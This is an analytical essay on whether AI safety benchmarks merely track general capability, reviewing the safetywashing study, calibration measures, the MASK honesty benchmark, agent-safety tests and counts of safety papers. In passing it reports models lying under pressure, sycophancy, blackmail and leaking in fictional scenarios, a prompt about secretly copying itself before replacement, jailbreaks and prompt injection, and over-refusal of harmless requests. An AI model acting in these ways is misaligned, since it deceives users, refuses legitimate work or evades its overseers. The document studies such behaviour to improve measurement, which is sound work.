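Robustness researchers try to make models behave well even when someone is trying to make them fail. Ren and colleagues set out the usual arguments about whether more capable models will become robust on their own. One side says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for trivial tricks. The other replies that people are intelligent and still see optical illusions, and that attackers improve along with defenders. Both arguments sound plausible, and each fits the results of some tests.

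ANLI fits the first argument. Its designers had people write examples that fooled the best language models of the time, and a fixed collection of this kind gets easier as models improve. AdvGLUE adds typos, word substitutions and irrelevant sentences to questions from GLUE, an ordinary language benchmark. These distortions do not lower its correlation with capability, which is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the corresponding original GLUE questions.

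The jailbreak tests fit the second argument. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. More capable chat models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well, and the pattern was much stronger among base models. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation between capability and resistance was −31.4% among chat models and −79.2% among base models. This is probably because more capable models are better at carrying out harmful requests, and training chat models to refuse them offsets part of this effect.

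Tests of image classifiers show the same split. Results on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test. The correlation was −41.8% for a test that uses projected gradient descent, which makes small changes to an image and adjusts them step by step until the classifier gets it wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests may be easier to use for safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model.

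Tests of whether models follow rules also vary in how closely they track general capability. The correlation was 57.8% for simple instructions such as word limits, 41.6% for basic scenarios with rules, and only 16.1% for scenarios where a user tries to talk the model into breaking the rules. The tests with adversarial pressure seem to measure something that the capability tests don't.

Ren and colleagues argue from such cases that chains of verbal reasoning are a poor guide to which safety problems more capable models will solve, and that alignment theory has been counterproductive when researchers have used it to make such predictions. They accept that speculation can help people notice possible dangers. Their results support the first claim well, because tests with very similar descriptions appear at opposite ends of the table. But the alternative they propose works only for problems that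 already have a test.

### Tests on which more capable models look less safe

The WMDP tests use multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues reversed the scores, so a model does better by getting more questions wrong. As expected, these scores have strong negative correlations with general capability, because models that know more in general also know more about dangerous subjects. A company can't improve these scores by training a larger model in the usual way. It has to remove or suppress the dangerous knowledge, which is what the tests are designed to measure.

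The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the answer the user seems to prefer, so it doesn't simply measure knowledge. More capable models did this more often, so capability correlated negatively with the safety score, and the correlation was almost the same in base models (−65.6%) as in chat models (−66.8%). MACHIAVELLI, which places models in text adventure games and measures power-seeking and harm, also correlated negatively with capability. But its scores varied little between models, so their ranking may not mean much.

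Based on these results, Ren and colleagues suggest a possible distinction between moral knowledge, which improves with capability, and a model's tendencies, which may not. A model could get nearly full marks on ETHICS and still flatter its users. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how closely each new test tracks capability, which seems sensible because intuitive distinctions often failed elsewhere in the study.

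A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be useless. Random scores, for example, would have a correlation close to zero. A low correlation can also be unstable, as it was for the bias tests. For CrowS-Pairs, it was −31.6% among base models and 28.5% among chat models, while for the ambiguous BBQ questions it was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. These figures suggest that capability has little to do with the results, but they don't show that the tests measure bias accurately.

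### How one measure of calibration hides accuracy

Calibration is the clearest example of how a safety score can turn into a capability score, because the reason can be worked out exactly. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when they can rely on a model.

The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what actually happened, with lower scores being better. Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence *c*, and answers of that kind are correct with probability *p*. Its expected score is then

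$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The first part is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second part doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and above 50% accuracy it shrinks as accuracy rises. For a model that uses many levels of confidence, each part is averaged over those levels. The RMS calibration error, a different measure, is the square root of the average of the first part alone.

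Three imaginary forecasters who answer yes-or-no questions show the difference.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. C is overconfident, always reporting 100% confidence, yet its Brier score is also far better than B's. If a company replaced B with C and reported only the Brier score, it would appear to have improved calibration when it had made it worse.

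The same thing happens with real models. On MMLU, chat models' Brier scores correlated 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. These correlations are with accuracy on the same test, not with the general capabilities score, so they aren't strictly comparable with the figures in the main table.

RMS calibration error isn't always independent of accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, its correlation among chat models was 47.9%, above the 40% line. This fell to −7.0% after Ren and colleagues applied temperature tuning, a simple correction that makes all of a model's answers more or less confident. The correlation for the Brier score stayed at 99.2%. The contrast between the two measures therefore holds, although the low figure for RMS calibration error depends partly on the test and the tuning.

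Forecaster B gets a perfect calibration score by saying "60%" every time, which is honest but doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The Brier score is a reasonable choice for comparing calibration methods on one model, because researchers can hold accuracy roughly constant. It is misleading for comparing different models, which is usually what a company does when it launches a new one.

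### The "bitter lesson" for safety research

Ren and colleagues use their results to argue about where safety researchers should put their effort. The argument takes its name from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) wrote that general methods that take advantage of computing power had been by far the most effective over 70 years of AI research. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems because this helps when computation is fixed. But computation kept getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that used more of it would outperform their systems.

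For safety, the argument implies that researchers shouldn't spend time on problems that larger models will solve anyway. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, future models will probably do better on it without any special effort. The published version of the paper therefore advises researchers to prioritize metrics that aren't highly correlated with scale. By this reasoning, funding work to improve ETHICS scores would mostly pay for progress that would have happened anyway, while funding work to reduce sycophancy would address a problem that has been getting worse.

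A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can mean that greater capability solves the safety problem, or that the benchmark fails to measure it. Suppose a model sometimes misinterprets its instructions in rare and dangerous ways, and that greater capability doesn't cure this. Its MT-Bench scores could keep rising while the danger remained, because the benchmark's 80 ordinary conversations are unlikely to reveal it. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about alignment tests. In that situation, researchers would be right to stop trying to raise the score, but they would still need to study the problem with a better test.

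The argument also depends on the trend continuing if safety researchers leave. Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons why models improve on so many tests at once. A single underlying ability may raise all the scores, or developers may be working separately on each skill their customers want. If the second explanation is right, each improvement takes separate work, and truthfulness might stop rising with capability once people stopped working on it. Epoch AI found weak evidence for the second explanation. After general capability, the next-largest pattern in the scores separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others, with Claude models strong at agentic tasks and weaker at advanced mathematics.

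A problem that larger models will solve in three years can still do harm in the meantime, and companies have to deal with it in the products they sell today. This is a good reason for developers to fix it, but a weaker reason for a safety foundation to pay for the work, since the companies' customers already want more accurate and reliable models.

Ren and colleagues also consider a safety technique successful if it ties safety to capability, so that each new generation of models becomes safer as it becomes more powerful. If a widely used training method did this for jailbreak resistance, its correlation with capability would rise from its present negative value to a strongly positive one, and researchers could move on to other problems. A high correlation is therefore less of a warning sign than it seems, because it may result from earlier successes in safety research. Checking this would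 require data on how the correlation has changed over time and what developers did to change it, which a single set of models from 2024 can't provide.

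## What critics and later studies say about the benchmark finding

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the 2024 study correlated closely with general capability, but work on those benchmarks can still be safety work. A proposal on truthfulness, for example, might make models more truthful than a larger training run alone could. A funder who assumed that none of this work was safety work would reject that proposal during a surge, along with every other proposal on truthfulness.

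*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarized the study on LessWrong. Only two readers commented, but both found weaknesses in the method, and adamk, a coauthor of the study, conceded much of what they said. Later studies have looked at newer models and other kinds of safety test.

### Safety properties that improve with scale

A property can improve as models grow and still need work from safety researchers. *The Sweet Lesson*, another forum post, argues that solutions to AI safety should get better as people use more computing power on them. One of its examples is debate, in which AI assistants argue with each other. A longer debate should make people more confident that they are encouraging honesty.

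Such methods would make safety scores rise with computing power, but only because someone invented them and developers paid to run them. The correlation test can't distinguish this from an improvement that larger models show without any safety work. In the formula *D* = *S* − *f(C)*, researchers have to estimate the expected score *f(C)* from real models, and most chat models have had some safety training. If every developer used debate, and used more of it on larger models, *f(C)* would include the benefit, and debate would seem to have had no effect.

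adamk and colleagues are mainly concerned with priorities. They think safety researchers may have only a small budget of computing power in a period when AI systems do much of the research on AI, and they don't want that budget to go to goals that amount to making models more intelligent. They also worry that without clear standards, priorities will depend on what a popular person supports or what a grantmaker happens to be excited about. That concern is reasonable, but a correlation alone can't show which goals those are.

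The post also exempts "diagnostic" benchmarks from its criticism. These check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For example, a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon should track capability. The criticism applies to benchmarks on which researchers try to raise the score.

Correlations can also change sign. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models did worse on it because they repeated misconceptions more often, but later, even larger models did better. A researcher who chose problems by their correlation with scale would have started working on truthfulness and then, a few years later, had reason to stop. adamk and colleagues think it reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy, which they currently recommend as a problem that scale won't solve.

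### What a comparison across models can't show about one method

A commenter, shash42, pointed out that the correlations describe how AI has developed so far. More capable models usually came out later, when developers knew more about safety, so better safety techniques could explain part of the correlation.

Suppose a developer releases three models that score 40, 60 and 80 on general exams and 45, 60 and 75 on a truthfulness test. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. But if the third model also had six months of truthfulness training, nobody can tell from these scores how much the training helped. The developer could find out by building the third model again without that training. If that version scored 62 on the truthfulness test, the training would have added 13 points.

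shash42 also predicted that the negative correlations for WMDP, the tests of hazardous knowledge, would turn positive if developers began removing such knowledge from their best models. There is now an example of how this could happen. When Desai and colleagues gave 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused to answer 666 of them. They counted refusals as wrong answers, and on these tests a wrong answer counts as safe. One of the more capable models in their sample therefore looked ignorant. With enough models like it, the correlation would change although the relationship between general ability and dangerous knowledge had not.

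In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist. adamk thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques. The study had analyzed base and chat models separately, but the differences between them were smaller and less consistent than expected.

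A more direct approach is to change one model and compare its scores. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests doing this by giving the model different personality traits. If its safety score changes while its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, stays the same, the safety test is probably measuring something besides competence. The test could still be measuring a style of answering, so researchers would also need evidence that the score predicts safe behavior.

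The other commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the study's use of both correlation and slope. For an ordinary linear correlation *r*, the two are connected by

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{s_S}{s_C}$$

where *s<sub>S</sub>* and *s<sub>C</sub>* are the standard deviations of the safety and capability scores. The capability scores are the same for every benchmark, so the slope adds only how widely the safety scores vary. Suppose two benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.9 with capability, but the standard deviation of their scores is 20 points on one and half a point on the other. A model that is one standard deviation more capable should gain 18 points on the first and 0.45 on the second. A safety technique worth five points could easily pass for a capability gain on the first, but not on the second.

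nostalgebraist suggested reporting the spread of scores openly, or using the slope alone, since a benchmark is useful for safetywashing if its score rises a lot with capability. adamk replied that the team hadn't thought closely about the choice and had wanted one standard measure for all benchmarks. The count of "around half" therefore uses only the correlation, and may include benchmarks whose scores barely move.

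### Models from the same developer

Models from one developer usually share training data, methods and safety policies, so ten models from two companies provide less evidence than ten from ten companies. Wang and colleagues examined this with up to 41 models from 12 developers. They compared capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA, with how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios and how well they resisted jailbreaks. The table shows the correlations among each developer's models, for developers with at least four models.

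| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

These groups are so small that chance matters. Four models would line up in exactly reversed order one time in 24 by chance, so Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. The table still shows that a correlation across all models can depend on which developers are in the sample. Models with similar exam scores also differed greatly in safety. Among three with nearly equal scores, o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaking, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

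Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving out one developer at a time. A strong correlation of +0.76 between MMLU and one safety score stayed between +0.72 and +0.82, while a correlation of +0.02 between two safety scores ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the weak and middling correlations than on the strong ones.

### Exams as material for oversight experiments

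Neither commenter discussed scalable oversight, but the 2024 paper's treatment of it is open to another objection. When an experiment uses questions from QuALITY or GPQA to test a method of supervision, the relevant result is how much the method improves a person's judgment. The AI model's own score on the questions comes from only one of the experiment's conditions.

Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be a judge's accuracy without help, *A*<sub>1</sub> the accuracy with help, and *A*<sub>max</sub> the accuracy of someone who has all the relevant information. The share of the gap that the method closes is

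$$G = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{A_{\max} - A_0}$$

Suppose judges choose between two answers to a question about a long passage they haven't read. They are right 50% of the time, while people who have read it are right 90% of the time. With advice from one AI model, the judges reach 58%, which closes 20% of the gap. After a debate between two copies of the same model, they reach 74%, which closes 60%. The model's own QuALITY score is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from the debate, and the correlation between QuALITY scores and capability doesn't measure it.

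It isn't obvious whether *G* would rise with capability. A more capable debater may explain the passage more clearly, or it may defend the wrong answer more persuasively. Only experiments with several models could settle this.

However, the objection doesn't hold for every oversight paper. If judges simply accept what the AI tells them, a more knowledgeable AI will raise their accuracy without any progress in supervision, and the complaint that some oversight research is repackaged capabilities work would be fair. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing methods using the same AI model and including cases where the model argues for a wrong answer.

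### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Several members of the 2024 team later tried to build an honesty benchmark that doesn't also measure knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief in order to make someone else accept it. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it is under no pressure to say anything else.

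Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers put the model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as drafting text for a public audience. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief about the fact.

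Another AI model then identifies which version of the fact each response supports. A program scores honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. In a check of 150 examples, the results agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. GPT-4o's later admissions of having lied also agreed with the results in 83.6% of the clear cases.

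Across 27 models, accuracy had a correlation of 87.3% with training compute, while the honesty score had a correlation of −59.9%. The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, including those where it evades the question or has no consistent belief. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model tells the truth more often.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Accurate beliefs |
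|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |

The smallest Qwen model scored much better on honesty than the largest, 84.6% against 50.8%, but it was openly honest less often. It usually said nothing definite or had no stable belief to contradict. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers excluded examples where a model had no belief, and disappeared when they also counted a model as dishonest if it lied in any of ten attempts.

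There is therefore fairly weak evidence that larger models become less honest, but much better evidence that they don't automatically become more honest, because none of these measures produced the strong positive correlation found for TruthfulQA. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same accuracy, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. *The MASK Benchmark* attributes such differences mainly to design decisions and later training.

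The study also tested two ways to make individual models more honest. Adding an instruction to be truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and 8.8% for Llama 2 13B. A training method that adjusts the model's internal activity toward patterns associated with honesty raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Because each comparison uses the same underlying model, differences between models can't explain the gains. Still, some of the improvement could come from evasion, and a full test of differential progress would check that general capability had stayed the same.

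### Safety tests for AI agents

The 2024 study mostly tested how models answer questions, while developers now use many of them as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers are a poor guide to its behavior as an agent. One of their short example prompts tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to piece together the same situation from emails, chat messages and files, most of them irrelevant, and could actually make the copy. They count ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI among the questionnaires, and acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary. If they are right, even a safety questionnaire whose scores are unrelated to capability could be a poor predictor of how an agent will behave.

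Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. The other three test the model as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure whether it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

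For R-Judge, the connection with capability depended on how the researchers scored the same answers.

| R-Judge measure | What it counts | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Score for always answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, the official measure | A combination of precision and recall | +0.76 | +0.62 | 0.690 |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of recall and specificity | +0.71 | +0.49 | 0.500 |
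| Recall | Unsafe records labeled unsafe | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.000 |
| Specificity | Safe records labeled safe | +0.16 | +0.07 | 0.000 |

Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its official score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

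The program scored higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored 0.702, barely more than the program.

Specificity correlates much less with capability, but a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score on it. Choosing the measure with the lowest correlation would therefore replace one bad test with another. Balanced accuracy gives any program that always gives the same answer 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. It also tracks capability quite closely, probably because recognizing danger in a long record takes some ability, so in this case the better safety measure has the higher correlation.

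AgentHarm has a different flaw. It scores agents lower the more of a harmful task they complete, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three of the larger tests, but it recognized only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe and resisted only 32% of InjecAgent's attacks. Its good AgentHarm score could partly reflect incompetence, much as small models in MASK avoided lying because they had no beliefs to contradict.

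### How small samples mislead

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) across 18 models between specificity on R-Judge, meaning how well a model clears safe records, and performance on AgentHarm. An earlier comparison of seven models had seemed to show a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. However, about a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also fell, from +0.85 in the first nine models to +0.16 in 20.

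The blackmail and leaking scenarios gave another unstable result. In the original 21 models, more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.16 in an enlarged group of 40 and +0.07 among the 19 new models alone. These figures don't establish that newer models have overcome the problem, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no change. Both correlations also have intervals that include zero. By contrast, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks.

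These samples are too small to rule out moderate correlations. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The researchers also ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

Another study supports the finding that agent-safety tests disagree. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks and calculated Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the tests rank the models identically. *W* was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings, so there was no sign of agreement. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was −0.2, calculated as (4*W* − 1)/3.

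This has a consequence for the 2024 finding. If two tests have correlations *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> with capability, their correlation with each other must be at least

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Two tests that each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability must have a correlation of at least 0.28 with each other. The four agent tests had an average correlation of −0.2 with one another, so they can't all have risen that closely with capability in these 12 models. Some may have risen while others fell. The tests can all still be valid, since resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful tasks are different things, but a developer can't substitute one for another.

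### What a low correlation leaves unchecked

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, usually with prepared prompts. Only 72 list the risks they leave out. The review doesn't measure correlations with capability, so it can't confirm or refute the estimate that around half of benchmarks are open to safetywashing.

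Yu and colleagues identify another way that safety scores can be misleading. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result is a simple pass or failure rate, which ignores how severe a failure is and how often the situation arises. They propose multiplying the failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, but the latter were over 100 times as common in a collection of real conversations. Their formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. A company could therefore raise its average score by improving refusals of rare requests, without improving general capability, and hardly change what users encounter. These numbers still leave out severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm may matter more than many sexual ones.

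### Which part of the finding holds for newer models

Desai and colleagues come closest to a replication, with 53 models and 48 benchmarks that passed their quality checks. They grouped benchmarks by what each benchmark's creators said it measured and compared the groups, rather than calculating a single capabilities score.

Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other kinds of safety test. But the average difference was only 0.04, and 0.06 among the 26 models released from October 2024 onward. The comparison ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, so it includes tests on which more capable models score as less safe. The result supports the 2024 claim that many safety tests are entangled with capability, but not that more capable models get better scores on every safety test.

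Tests of refusal are an exception. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones that sounded dangerous. The average correlation between the two kinds of test was −0.42, or −0.30 among the newer models. A developer can make a model refuse more requests of both kinds without making it more capable or better at telling them apart. A gain in refusals of harmful requests is therefore more convincing if the developer also reports how often the model refuses harmless ones.

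Test format may also account for some of the apparent connection with capability. Results from benchmarks in which another AI model grades written answers resembled each other more than results from benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. A multiple-choice test of refusal gave results closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of written refusal tests. This may help explain why the correlation for TruthfulQA fell sharply in the 2024 study when chat models wrote their own answers.

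For newer models, the finding holds best for particular tests that reward knowledge or reasoning. The share of safety progress that is really capability progress depends on which benchmarks, scoring rules and models researchers choose, so the finding doesn't support a general estimate of half.

The problem has nevertheless continued in practice. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy, which tracks reasoning, was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Readers could easily have mistaken better reasoning for less bias.

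## What counts of papers and grants show about the growth of AI safety

AI safety has grown very quickly by counts of both papers and money. These counts give a good idea of the surge's size, but they don't reliably show how much of it is relabeling, because old work under a new name can look the same as new work in a list of papers.

### The rise in safety papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the period, but that growth alone would have raised the number of safety papers to only about 99.

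The number grew at its fastest rate between 2023 and 2024, when it more than tripled, from 160 to 580. Training a researcher takes years, so many of the people behind that increase had probably been publishing on something else. The counts end before public attention surged in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, trace that surge to an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the risk of human extinction and to calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies.

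Silva and Oduro used a model to sort the papers, by title and abstract, into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. Borderline papers went into safety or ethics. Silva and Oduro then used a second model to determine whether safety was a side note in the paper or at least one of its main goals, and dropped the papers where it was a side note. This left 2,182 of the 3,172 candidates.

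The second judgment is the least reliable part of the method. A model from another developer agreed with it in 85% of cases, but both models kept most of the papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Here kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 72% of cases. But one of the authors reviewed 34 papers on which the models disagreed and found that the study's model was right on 29.

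This judgment greatly affects the growth rate. The share of papers that passed the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year than the final share. That gap is small relative to the final share in 2025 (about 8% instead of 6.4%) but large relative to the final share in 2020 (at least 2% instead of 0.5%). By the looser count, safety's share grew about fourfold rather than 13-fold.

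These figures also imply that no more than about a quarter of the candidates in 2020 treated safety as a main goal, compared with about four-fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that safety research became more committed as it grew, but researchers may have learned to mention safety more prominently in their abstracts. The models processed only titles and abstracts, so they couldn't have distinguished between these explanations.

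### How the definition changes the count

Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in leading AI developers' safety policies. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put general reliability work in a separate class, partly so that ordinary gains in reliability don't count as safety.

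One of their rules probably accounts for some of the growth. They count research on attacking image classifiers as reliability and research on attacking language models as safety. A group that looked for images that fool classifiers in 2020 and for prompts that fool chatbots in 2025 would therefore have moved from reliability to safety. About a quarter of the safety papers concern attacks or resistance to them. The group would have partly redirected its work, since the systems and the possible harms are new, but its methods may be much the same.

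A broader definition of AI safety gives a different picture of the field. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They kept those that cited a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation and had lessons beyond a single application. Of the remaining 383 papers, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and worry that a narrow focus on existential risk will drive away people who do it.

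Under Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's definition, a group that has always studied noisy data was doing safety research long before the surge, while Silva and Oduro would probably classify its work as reliability research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended their search in November 2023, so their review can't show how the broader field changed during most of the rise.

To measure how much the definition of safety matters, Silva and Oduro compared their results with *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which also counts robustness and several related subjects as safety. Silva and Oduro had classified 1,882 of the papers that it counts as safety research, and they agreed about only 27% of them. They put 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers use safety terms in another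 sense, such as "safe" for a learning algorithm that avoids untested actions.

These disagreements do not show how much work was relabeled, because most authors may have described their work accurately, using a word that has several meanings. But anyone could make the field look nearly four times as large by choosing the broader definition.

If much of the growth in safety papers came from relabeled reliability papers, the reliability class should have shrunk as a share of all papers over the same period. Silva and Oduro don't give yearly figures for that class, but they plan to release the data once their paper is accepted. Even a clear fall could be due to reliability researchers who really changed subject, rather than to relabeling.

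### What the new safety papers are about

The growth was very uneven. The estimates in the table come from multiplying the shares that Silva and Oduro report by the number of safety papers in each year. They are approximate, and the 2020 estimates are so small that a few papers could change them a lot.

| Subject | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
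| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Attacks, defenses, alignment training and threat evaluation | 18% | 6 | 60% | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |

Interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, lost much of its share of the field even though the number of papers on it rose about 22-fold. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave, shrank to a tiny share of the field, but conferences accepted slightly more papers on it than before. Despite the smaller share, these counts contain no evidence that the surge drove theorists out of the field.

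The second row combines work with very different risks of relabeling. Across all six years, it includes 398 papers on alignment training, which can also make models more capable. Research on attacks against language models is harder to confuse with capabilities research, although a paper can describe a new attack without making any system safer.

Few papers in any year dealt directly with the most extreme risks. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. More such work exists, because the count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish a lot. The count also doesn't record whether a paper made differential progress. Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, but the classification didn't check whether the papers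 separated gains in safety from gains in capability.

### Traces of relabeling, redirection and new entry

People can also enter safety research from outside AI or at the start of their careers, with no earlier AI work to relabel or abandon. The table shows how each kind of growth should appear in records of papers and grants.

| Source of growth | The authors | Their work | The field they came from |
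|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Already published on AI | Same methods, tests and references, described in new words | Appears to shrink |
| Redirection | Already published on AI | New problems, and usually new methods and references | Really shrinks, unless others replace them |
| New entry | Have no earlier AI papers | Nothing earlier to compare | AI research elsewhere stays the same size |

Yearly totals can't separate the first two rows, because that requires following the same people over time. Neither Silva and Oduro nor Roytburg and Miller does this. Roytburg and Miller have data on authors, but only for papers they classified as safety or ethics, so an author who published ten papers on computer vision and then one on safety appears in their data with only one paper.

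Still, many of the people they counted have only a slight connection with the field. Of 20,690 authors, just 22% had two or more papers in the collection. Among the 9,634 whose work was entirely about safety, about 87% had only one. Some of these people were probably students who had just started, and others may have helped with one project or tried out the label once. One would expect few repeat authors if many people were following a fashion, but also if many had arrived too recently to publish twice.

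Funders say they have seen researchers change direction. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million in 2025, mentions many researchers who had switched into safety in the previous few years. A comment on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* credits one grantmaker with funding dozens of projects, many by people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. Grantmakers know more about their applicants than anyone who reads only abstracts, but they also have an incentive to believe their grants made a difference.

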